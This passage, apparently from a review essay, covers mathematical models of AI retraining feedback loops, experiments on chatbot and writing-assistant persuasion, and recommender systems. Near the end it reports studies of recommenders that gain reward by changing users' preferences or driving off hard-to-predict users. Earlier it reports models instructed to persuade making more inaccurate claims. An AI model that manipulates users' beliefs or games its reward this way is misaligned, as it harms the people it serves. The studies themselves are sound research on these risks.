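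With a gain of g, an initial shift s is followed by further shifts of gs, g²s and so on. This is a geometric series, and if g is below 1 the total is s/(1 − g). Here the mean goes from 0.47 to 0.527 before any retraining, then to 0.543, 0.548 and finally 0.55. Retraining increases the total shift from 0.057 to 0.08, so most of the movement happens before retraining begins. With a gain of 0.9, the total shift would have been ten times the initial one.

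Without the offset, a population that starts at 0.47 with an AI centred on 0.47 stays there however many times developers retrain. If something has already pushed the mean to 0.527, retraining without the offset brings it back towards 0.47, through 0.486 and then 0.475. In this model, repeated retraining amplifies a persistent bias but does not create one. With the offset, the mean reaches the same 0.55 whether developers retrain after every exchange of posts or wait for opinion to settle. An auditor would therefore learn more from finding the source of the offset than from counting how often a company retrains.

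In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves a more general result of this kind. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and shows the promising ones more prominently, which makes people watch them longer. Watch time is then the sum of two parts. The first depends on the video and not on the prediction, so Hardt calls it the stable signal. The second is the prediction multiplied by a feedback coefficient, which corresponds to the loop gain. If the coefficient is between −1 and 1, repeated retraining brings the predictions to the stable signal divided by one minus the coefficient. If it is 0.5, for instance, the predictions end up at twice the stable signal.

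Even when positive feedback is stronger than that, developers can force the process to settle by penalising large predictions during training. If the feedback is equally strong for every video, the predictions then stay in the right proportion to one another, though their overall size will be wrong. The penalty prevents runaway growth, but the stable signal may still be false or objectionable, such as a prejudice that people held before the software arrived.

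Hardt also shows that three successive versions of a system are enough to work out the strength of the feedback, because each change is a fixed multiple of the one before. In the worked example, the mean moves by 0.057 and then by 0.016, and the ratio of the second change to the first is the gain, 0.286. As Hardt points out, the method fails when outside events also move the signal between versions. This nearly always happens in politics.

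### An AI that averages a population's beliefs

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, include retraining in their model from the start. In the model, people want to know a single number, such as how many jobs a proposed mine would bring. Each person gets only one noisy clue, at the beginning. The best possible group estimate is the plain average of all the clues, and the learning gap is the distance between that average and the belief the group finally agrees on.

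Groups can miss the best estimate even without AI. If a majority is twice the size of a minority and people are more likely to have ties within their own group, each majority member has more ties and therefore more influence in a DeGroot network. The paper's equations imply that when ties within a group are five times as likely as ties across groups, the majority's clues get about 76% of the weight in the final consensus, rather than their fair share of 67%.

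The AI takes a weighted average of current beliefs, with training weights that reflect how much each group appears in its data. It then updates, and so do the people who use it:

AI's next output = ρ × (its last output) + (1 − ρ) × (weighted average of current beliefs)

a person's next belief = (1 − β) × (average of neighbours' beliefs) + β × (AI's output).

A low ρ means fast updating, and β is how much a person relies on the AI. Every step is an average, so nothing in this model can grow without limit, and the AI can only change how much each person's clues count.

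Acemoglu and colleagues' main theorem is about developers who don't know exactly how divided society is or who uses their product. They prove that when ρ is above a threshold, some range of training weights shrinks the learning gap for every level of segregation within given bounds and every pattern of reliance. Below the threshold, where updating is fast, essentially no weights do this. A fast aggregator copies current beliefs, which already give the majority too much weight, and feeds the same imbalance back to everyone. The proof assumes that the possible levels of segregation are fairly high, though they say this only simplifies the argument. The theorem doesn't imply that a fast AI always misleads people, since developers who knew a society's ties and habits precisely might find weights that worked.

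The paper's formula for the final consensus suggests that updating the AI slowly helps in this model because it preserves a record from before AI influenced anyone. As updating slows towards a standstill, the AI keeps repeating its average of people's first clues, and everyone eventually adopts that average. If developers gave the majority its fair 67% of the training weight, the group would then reach the best possible estimate, however segregated it was.

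The theorem's support for slow retraining depends heavily on the assumption that all the evidence arrives at the start and the truth never changes. In the model, the number of jobs stays fixed, so being out of date does an AI no harm. The answers to public questions do change, which is why Wihbey worries about epistemic anachronism. Slow retraining protects old independent evidence but delays new evidence, and the theorem measures only the protection. It is a good argument for keeping an archive of text from before chatbots, but a weaker one for retraining less often.

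Correcting unbalanced data is also difficult. In the example with a two-to-one majority, an AI that gives the majority more than 80% of its training weight always makes learning worse, and more so as segregation rises. If developers overcorrect by giving the minority more than half the weight, and people rely on the AI only lightly, learning improves only at moderate levels of segregation. This is because the correction is unnecessary and overshoots in a well-mixed society, while in a very divided one too few ties connect the groups to limit its effect.

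The paper's alternative is several local aggregators instead of one global one. Its model has two topics, each known at first hand by only one group, such as mining by miners and hospitals by nurses. Each local aggregator learns about its topic only from the group that knows it, and that group relies on the aggregator more than outsiders do. A local aggregator can be a specialised AI, a newspaper or a community website. Having local aggregators improves learning on both topics compared with having no aggregator. Replacing them with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic, because one set of training weights can't favour both the miners on mining and the nurses on hospitals.

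Part of this result follows from the set-up. People who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero and share it, and their neighbours average it in as if it were evidence. Almost any method of giving the informed group more weight will then help. The model also assumes that somebody has correctly identified the informed group, but on a contested question people often disagree about who is informed. The case for local systems is still fairly strong for facts such as hospital waiting times or the state of the roads. That case does little to settle whether people should pay higher taxes to improve them, since no group has special evidence about what everyone ought to want.

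Wihbey's imagined AI news outlet would count as a local aggregator if its agent learned mainly from the region's residents. If a thousand such outlets ran on the same commercial model, each would cover local news, but the shared model would shape much of how they select and describe it, making them partly global. The paper leaves such mixed systems to future research.

### Counting the same evidence twice

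The double counting that Qiu and colleagues describe, in which people and AI each take the other's agreement as new evidence, also has an exact form. One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Unlike the people in the previous model, they keep getting fresh measurements, which are noisy but correct on average. Each person combines their own measurements with the AI's stated belief, and the AI learns from everyone's combined beliefs. In each case the average gives more weight to whoever is more confident, after a discount for limited trust. The AI discounts each person's confidence by a factor λ1, and people discount the AI's by λ2. (These have nothing to do with stubbornness.)

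Suppose everyone's confidence rises by one unit. The AI receives this increase from N − 1 people, and its own confidence rises by (N − 1)λ1. Its output then raises each person's confidence by a further (N − 1)λ1λ2, even though nobody has measured anything new. If (N − 1)λ1λ2 is above 1, this recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add confidence only at a steady rate. Eventually, a new measurement carries too little weight to correct an earlier mistake.

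Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if (N − 1)λ1λ2 is at most 1, and almost surely never do if it is above 1. In fifteen simulations with the product at 0.9, the group found the right answer, while at 1.1 every run settled on a wrong one. The theorem still holds when trust differs from person to person and changes slowly over time, provided that the total of mutual trust stays above the threshold.

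The threshold for lock-in looks low. With a hundred users, the AI and its users need only give each other's confidence slightly more than a tenth of its face value. With a million users, a thousandth would be enough. But this assumes that the AI's trust in each user stays the same as the number of users grows, and the paper itself notes that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI instead divided a fixed amount of trust among all its users, so that (N − 1)λ1 equalled 1, the threshold would no longer depend on the number of users. Lock-in would then require λ2 to be above 1, which means that people trust the AI's judgment more than their own. That may well be true of some users on some subjects, but it is a much stronger condition.

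In this proof, a "false" belief is one with a permanent error, however small. The population locks in a blend of many people's early measurements, and independent errors partly cancel out, so a large population could lock in an answer very close to the truth. The danger is much greater if early errors all point the same way, for instance because everyone first heard about a subject from the same mistaken report. In the model, such a population grows more certain of the report each time someone repeats it.

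In the model, people never realize that the AI has been learning from them. Developers who tracked which opinions their earlier AI models had influenced could give those opinions less weight, which would slow or stop the growth in confidence. They could probably do this only partly, because people seldom remember where they got an opinion. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning about what happens when nobody tracks this influence. The paper's simulation with chatbots and its test on real chat logs are separate evidence.

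### Errors that spread and come back

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, study when circulating errors die out and when they grow. They measure error as distortion, the distance between a person's beliefs and the truth, and track the average distortion in society, e, and the distortion in the AI's output, q.

next e = (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α × e + μ(1 − κ) × q]

next q = γ × q + (1 − γ) × e

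People get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from one another. α is how much the network magnifies errors as people repeat and reshare them, and δ is the share of error that people catch or forget. A regulator or company filters out a share κ of the AI's errors before they reach anyone. During retraining, the AI keeps a share γ of its old state and takes the rest from society.

The tipping point is where an error exactly reproduces itself, with e and q equal and unchanging. Putting that into the equations gives the stability condition:

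(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)] < 1.

Errors die out if the left side is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The speed of retraining, γ, does not appear in this condition, so it affects only how quickly errors grow or die out.

Suppose α is 1.1, people catch 5% of errors, AI supplies 20% of their information and nobody filters it. The left side is about 1.03, so errors grow. Filtering out about 14% of the AI's errors would bring the left side just below 1. Bos and Bosi use this effect to argue for regulating AI output before it circulates instead of correcting users afterwards.

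Their condition doesn't support their further conclusion that, wherever the human network is stable by itself, wider use of AI requires stronger filtering. The left side is a weighted average of α(1 − δ) and (1 − κ)(1 − δ), with weights set by the share of AI in people's information sets. The second number is always below 1 because people catch at least some errors. The first is below 1 exactly when errors would die out in the human network without AI. In that case, the average is also below 1, even without filtering. Errors can grow only if the human network already magnifies them by itself, and then wider use of AI helps. In the example, raising AI's share from 20% to 50% brings the left side just below 1 without any filter, because people pass fewer errors to one another.

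Taken literally, the equations describe AI adding to an existing problem. But AI could also cause one by lowering δ, the share of errors people catch. The paper includes a small game in which checking facts takes effort and people check less when AI content is more common or less accurate. Suppose α is 1.05, AI supplies 30% of information without a filter, and people catch 10% of errors. The left side is then about 0.93. If people came to rely on AI so much that they caught only 2%, it would rise to about 1.01 and errors would start to grow. On this reading, it is more important to measure whether people who use AI check facts less than to measure how much AI text is in circulation.

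Filtering is still useful in a stable network. In one version of the model, the AI has a constant error of its own and doesn't retrain. If α is 1, people get half their information from AI, and 10% of errors are caught, society's distortion settles at about 82% of the AI's. Filtering out half of the AI's errors would cut this to 41%. In the retraining version, every error eventually disappears from a stable network, as in the worked case without an offset, because the AI has no lasting source of error and learns from an improving society.

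Warnings about informational collapse also need some caution, because Bos and Bosi present their equations as an approximation that holds while beliefs are close to the truth. The equations can show that a small error would start to grow, but not how far it would grow. Segregation doesn't change the tipping point in their model, though it lets errors survive longer inside a group. If a few platforms or accounts hold most of the influence, filtering those does more good than spreading the same effort evenly.

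### What holds opinion in place

Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions. Tsirtsis and colleagues rely most on data, using real networks and a measured editing bias, but they choose the levels of stubbornness and the share of users who let AI edit their posts. The other three papers treat trust, reliance and checking as free parameters. Small changes to these parameters can change the results considerably. In the worked case with retraining, reducing λ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the final mean from 0.55 to 0.65. Nobody has a good estimate of λ for political opinions that people form partly through chatbots.

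Three of the four models are about beliefs rather than preferences. They assume a true answer and measure a learning gap, a false consensus or a distortion by its distance from that answer. There is no true answer of this kind for someone weighing smaller classes against a higher school tax. Changed beliefs can change what people want, and the finding that an AI quietly alters whose views count applies to preferences as well. But a theorem about convergence on falsehood doesn't show that preferences are corrupted. The opinions in the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues could be preferences, although the model can't distinguish a person whose values changed from one who learned something.

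None of the models includes two AI systems competing on the same topic, so they can't show whether competing systems would correct one another or make the same mistakes. The models also leave out elections, elites who pay to influence public opinion, and the ways voters and officials might change the AI through politics.

The models' most useful lesson is probably that anchors matter. An anchor is whatever keeps supplying opinion that the AI didn't shape. In the worked case, the anchor is innate opinion. The loop gain stays below 1 as long as λ is above zero, but at zero nothing stops the mean from moving until it reaches the end of the scale. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model the anchor is the first round of clues, and in Qiu and colleagues' model it is the stream of new measurements, which works until people become too confident to heed it.

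The models mostly guarantee that these anchors stay independent, but real life doesn't, because something has to shape people's innate opinions. If a new generation grew up taking the settled 0.55 as its starting point, and the AI kept its offset of 0.2, that generation would settle at 0.63 and the next at 0.71. Each generation's opinions would look stable to anyone who studied that generation alone. A measured loop gain well below 1 would therefore be reassuring about the next few years but only weak evidence about the next fifty.

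Anchors are probably also stronger on some subjects than on others. Schumpeter thought that experience often corrects people's views about their work and their town, but seldom their views about national or foreign affairs. If he was right, AI should have more trouble changing opinions about potholes than about a distant war, and researchers who measure the loop gain only on local questions would underestimate it.

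## Experiments on chatbots, AI answers and writing tools

Randomised experiments can measure how far AI moves a person's opinion, which modellers of the loop have to assume. Researchers randomly assign people to use, say, a chatbot or a search engine, ask for their opinions afterwards, and treat the average difference between the groups as the effect of the AI. Most of these experiments last minutes, and the largest effects come from chatbots that researchers had told to win an argument. The experiments show fairly well what AI can do to opinion, but they are weaker evidence of what it does when people use it to plan a holiday or fix a spreadsheet.

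### Chatbots told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. In each persuasive conversation, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants moved about 12 points towards the model's position after talking with the most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and about 9 points after talking with xAI's Grok 3. Talking with GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, moved people 52% further than reading a 200-word message it had written.

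Giving chatbots personal information about participants, so that they could tailor their arguments, added less than half a point on average. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Adjustments developers make after the main training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a model to pick, from a dozen possible replies, the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, so a persuader doesn't need a leading company's best system. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values were less effective than the simple instruction.

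An automated checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of all the models' claims accurate. But when the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to argue from information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive.

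*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments, covering the 2024 presidential election in the United States, the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Each participant had three to five exchanges with a model that argued for one side. More than 2,000 people took part in the American presidential experiment. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with a model that favoured her. The Spokesman-Review reported that models arguing for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not be the same in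 a real campaign, because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

Newer models are also more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far conversations moved people's views on ten British policy questions, compared with a control group that chatted with a chatbot about something other than politics. Ordinary members of the public moved their partners 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, 8.3. Six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged about 13 points. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

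Speed seems to explain most of the advantage. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' pace and length, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than coached debaters.

These participants were also poor at spotting errors. The share of their partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly they felt that the partner had made things up. People may therefore catch very few errors in a fast conversation full of figures, and the share they catch matters a lot in Bos and Bosi's equations. People who could stop and look things up would presumably catch more.

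### Slanted models without a mission

Wihbey's argument doesn't require anyone to instruct a model to persuade people. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested a situation closer to the one he describes in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and gave them either a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions that made it liberal or conservative, or a neutral version for comparison. In one task, participants used the model to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end in divorce. In another, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services.

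In the first task, participants rated their support for proposals on a seven-point scale. For proposals that conservatives usually back, the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high among Democrats who used the conservative model as among those who used the neutral one. For proposals that liberals usually back, the odds were about 4.2 times as high. In the budget task, Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Noticing the bias did not reduce its effect.

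These are large effects, but the researchers chose obscure subjects so that few people would have firm opinions, and they measured opinions only immediately afterwards. Even the neutral model moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on proposals that liberals usually back, which left little room for the liberal model to move them further. A model can thus change opinions without a deliberate slant, perhaps only by explaining what a policy is for.

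*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports similar results from a study in *PNAS Nexus*. In the study, popular chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions, even though the summaries were accurate and the questions neutral. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, the researchers attribute the shift to biases that the models picked up in training. A historian's summary would also shift some opinions, so a shift alone doesn't prove bias.

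### Assistants that finish people's sentences

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people online to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these participants were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. Their answers in a later attitude survey also moved towards the assistant's side.

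The effect on the posts matters separately from the effect on the writers, because other people read the posts and later models may train on them. A biased assistant could therefore put opinions into the public record that the writers never came to hold. That would be enough to start the data path, even if any change in the writers' private opinions disappeared the next day.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments that repeated the design with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and whether felons should vote. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Particle News' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a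 five-point scale and reports some shift even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. Most participants did not recognise the bias, and warning them about it made no meaningful difference.

Warnings have worked better with chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a general warning before a model tried to change their minds, and the warning reduced the model's influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. A short message that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced the correction's effect by 28%. Warnings may work better with chatbots because readers can see that the claims are not their own and discount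 them, whereas writers quickly absorb a suggested phrase into what they were going to say.

AI help with writing doesn't always change people's opinions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that suggested ways to rephrase messages in divisive political conversations. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both people became more willing to let opponents speak, but their policy positions didn't change. The assistant didn't favor either side, so the shifts in the other experiments were probably caused by the AI's bias rather than by the use of AI itself.

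### Looking things up

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics want information, and the results for this use are more reassuring. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, asked 1,147 people in the United Kingdom to research topics such as immigration and climate change. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the rest used a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost the same amount on a seven-point scale. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes and the search engine users took about 20.

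Participants' policy views shifted too, on average in a progressive direction and by the same amount in both groups. The right comparison for AI is what people would otherwise have read, and by that standard the chatbots added nothing to the average shift. But chatbot users who all get similar answers could still grow more alike, which an average would not show.

In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, GPT-4o changed beliefs no more when instructed to persuade users or flatter their existing views than it did without those instructions. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, and the reported analysis averages over both sides, so opposite shifts could have cancelled out. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the large persuasion experiments. Luettgau and colleagues note that most search engines now offer AI summaries, so a repeat of their experiment would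 partly compare one AI tool with another.

Two American experiments also found that chatbots can teach people about politics. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey had people look up crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or with no help. ChatGPT users learned more than those without help, and about as much as Google users. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 California voters either the state's official guide to the November 2024 ballot propositions or a GPT-4o mini chatbot that drew on the same guide. The chatbot improved accuracy on in-depth questions by 18% and halved the rate at which people were highly confident in a wrong answer, but made no difference on basic questions.

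The benefits may be uneven. Jaidka and Furniturewala conclude in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* that chatbots can widen differences in political knowledge between men and women. Biased answers are another risk. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested biased answer boxes above search results and biased spoken replies from a digital assistant, before modern chatbots existed. They found that these could shift votes, but the 1,736 American participants were choosing between candidates for prime minister of Australia, whom they knew almost nothing about.

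### From beliefs to preferences

The feedback loop works only if AI changes what people want, and changing their factual beliefs doesn't always do that. BallotBot users understood the propositions better than other voters while they had access to the chatbot, but it had no clear effect on whether or how they voted. The estimates for voting are imprecise, so the study may have missed a modest effect.

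Policy attitudes shifted by 9 to 13 points in the persuasion experiments. Candidate preferences also shifted, but by less in the one American presidential race with published figures cited here. Attitudes probably shifted mostly because people's beliefs changed, since the number of checkable claims predicted how far people moved and appeals to their values worked poorly. If that explanation is right, better information could in principle move people back.

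A change in values would be harder to reverse than a change in factual beliefs, because there might be no fact to correct. Experiments have barely tested whether AI can change people's values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people made a decision with either a neutral chatbot or one that framed its answers around particular values. This design can show whether the framing changes a decision, but not whether it changes values, because someone who responds to an appeal to loyalty may already have valued loyalty. To detect a change in values, researchers would need to measure how people rank values such as loyalty and fairness before and after long use of an AI, on questions it never discussed.

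*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a two-wave experiment with 1,968 people, in which GPT-4 weakened political attitudes but did not strengthen them. This is some evidence against the idea that AI mainly hardens opinions, and so against lock-in. But people who become less sure of their opinions may also be easier for the next chatbot to persuade.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

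In almost all these experiments, the researchers choose the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people talk about whatever they liked. They built a general-purpose assistant on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks to get used to the assistant, 1,422 of them received a version secretly instructed to argue briefly against their position on universal basic income (a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others kept the unmodified assistant, and at the end 632 of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their position.

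The eight-week stealth version moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. If a proposal for $1,500 a month had been on the ballot, the stealth version would have changed its support by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, and the true effect could be zero or nearly 4 points.

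Part of the tenfold gap exists because basic income seldom came up. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and four in ten of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create openings. Adjusting for this doubles the effect to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of 0.36. Some of the remaining gap may be because the effect faded over time. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, the adjusted effect was 0.14, although they weren't a random group. The stealth messages were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

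Repetition didn't make up for this. Participants whose earlier conversations had suggested many openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few, but their views shifted no more. The effect showed no sign of growing over the seven weekly surveys. Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried harder to persuade users might lose customers.

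This is the best evidence so far against the fear that a company could covertly persuade its users. It is weaker evidence against the loop, which doesn't depend on inserting one policy into conversations about something else. If a model's slant affects its answers when people ask about tax, housing or schools, those users have chosen the subject and are paying attention. Velez and colleagues tested a small version of this during the first four weeks, when they paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that was either balanced or secretly favourable. The favourable assistant moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the stealth effect on basic income.

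*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyzed real conversations and found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' political messages. A slant in AI answers would therefore reach people mostly through tasks such as help with a benefits form or an explanation of a court ruling, and hardly ever through a debate. No trial has yet measured how months of such help affect users' opinions.

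### How fast the effects fade

Researchers seldom contact participants again, but those who did found that much of the effect had gone.

| Experiment | Subject | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and colleagues | California ballot propositions | 1 week | No advantage in quiz scores over the official guide |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% of the effect (0.101 standard deviations) |
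| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British policies, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% of the effect |
| Lin and colleagues | Elections and a ballot measure | More than a month | About a third of the effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policies, with six models | 5–10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |

The experiments used different models and subjects, so the rows can't be read as a single curve, but they suggest that the effect drops steeply at first and then more slowly. Human persuaders fared worse in the 2026 experiments, where their effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The same researchers tested whether AI could raise donations to the charity Save the Children. It raised far more than professional canvassers did on the day, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

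Something like the anchors in the mathematical models seems to pull people back towards their earlier opinions. How much this weakens the loop depends on how quickly the return link works. An election a month after a conversation would reflect roughly a third of the change, and one ten months later perhaps a seventh. But a post that someone writes the same evening stays online and still expresses the full change, so a model can learn from it long after the author has returned to their earlier opinion. Regular use could also renew the effect before it fades. Hackenburg and colleagues call for tests of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound it, and the basic-income trial suggests only that brief, scattered remarks don't.

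### Why campaigns move so few votes

Political scientists have good reasons to doubt that a new persuasion technology will change elections. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. They found exceptions, such as when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but this effect faded before the vote. By election day, most voters know the candidates' parties and have heard the main arguments from both sides.

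The conversational effects look much larger than this, but much of the difference probably comes from the setting. Professional canvassers also moved people by 6.9 points in the British experiments, with the same paid participants, in the same quiet text window, and with the same survey minutes later. Canvassers have little effect in general elections, so a chatbot's 13-point effect may shrink similarly there. Most of the British effects are also on policy views, where people have less to guide them than when a candidate has a party label.

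A simple calculation shows how both findings could be true. The lasting shift in a population's average opinion is roughly the share of people who have a persuasive conversation, times the conversation's immediate effect, times the share of that effect that lasts. If one voter in ten had a conversation that moved their opinion by 12.9 points, and 15% of the effect lasted until the vote, average opinion would move by about 0.2 points. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and it matters most. People who start political conversations with chatbots are also likely to follow politics already, and their opinions tend to be harder to change.

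To reconcile the two literatures properly, researchers would have to offer AI conversations to a random group of voters during a real campaign, let them ignore the offer, and measure their choices after the election. They would also have to let the other side reply, since both parties in a campaign can buy access to the same model. Most persuasion experiments present only one side.

The providers' own slants might also cancel out, but only if they differ. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models from five families to improve people's posts on contested subjects while keeping their meaning. The families introduced largely similar biases, for instance in favour of feminism and against atheism, possibly because their training data overlap. Product design can produce a different slant. On X, Grok's explanations were more likely to support posts against abortion than posts for abortion rights,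 and the researchers traced this to one guideline from the company.

Even opposite slants would cancel out only in the average. If one model moved half the population two points to the left and another moved the other half two points to the right, a national poll would show no change, but the two groups would be four points further apart.

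## Experiments on social media feeds and search rankings

A recommender system picks what people see even when they have asked for nothing in particular. It can reach many people who would never bring up politics with a chatbot, which mostly responds to requests. Software that learns to keep people clicking may also learn to change what they like, if that brings in more clicks. This would not require anyone at the company to want to change people's opinions.

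### When changing the reader pays

Suppose a recommender chooses one reader's stories for two weeks. If it shows her a mix of subjects, she clicks on 5 stories a week. If it shows her only crime stories, she clicks on 4 in the first week because she finds them repetitive, but they make her more worried about crime, and she clicks on 8 in a second week of them. A recommender trained to maximise each week's clicks separately shows her the mix both weeks and gets 10 clicks. One trained to maximise the total over both weeks shows her crime stories both times and gets 12.

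By her original tastes, each week of crime stories is worth only 4, so the second plan scores 8 and the first scores 10. Her clicks don't show the loss, because she now wants what she is getting. She may also want longer prison sentences, although nobody designed the software to persuade her of anything.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works through a similar case, in which an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the AI loses 100 points on the first showing, but that showing turns him into a believer who values each later one at 100 points. The AI breaks even after two showings and is ahead from the third. The paper also proves more generally that, in simple cases where such a change is permanent, an AI that plans far enough ahead always does best by causing the change if the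 changed person yields a higher average reward in the long run.

Making a recommender plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces trust later, so a recommender that counts only immediate clicks will keep showing it when one that planned further ahead would stop. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. And if crime stories had got 6 clicks in the first week, the recommender that counts only immediate clicks would have shown them too, and changed the reader's tastes as a by-product.

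Tying the system to people's original preferences can lock those preferences in. If Bob was already a believer when developers recorded what he wanted, the system would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such a system. Each one either can reward unwelcome influence or is so cautious that the AI may do almost nothing.

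A system can also score better by making people easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender that developers score on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can improve if it learns more about its users or if it changes its user base. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their name for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. Users' interests may change, or users who are hard to predict may leave. On a platform's dashboard, these departures could look much like mass persuasion even if nobody had changed their mind.

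### What the simulations show

The evidence in these papers that recommenders act on such incentives comes from simulated users. Krueger and colleagues built a simple simulated news site where readers' interest in a topic always grew when the top story covered it, and readers who disliked the top story came back less often. Some drift in readers' interests was therefore built in, and the experiment tested whether the training method could increase it. When the researchers trained twenty recommenders side by side and repeatedly replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest, readers' interests moved faster and further, but only once the recommender's accuracy passed about 60%.

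So developers could adopt a better training method, without changing a system's stated goal, and end up with software that changes its users more. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each recommender between separate groups of users, so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in their simplest tests but not on the simulated news site.

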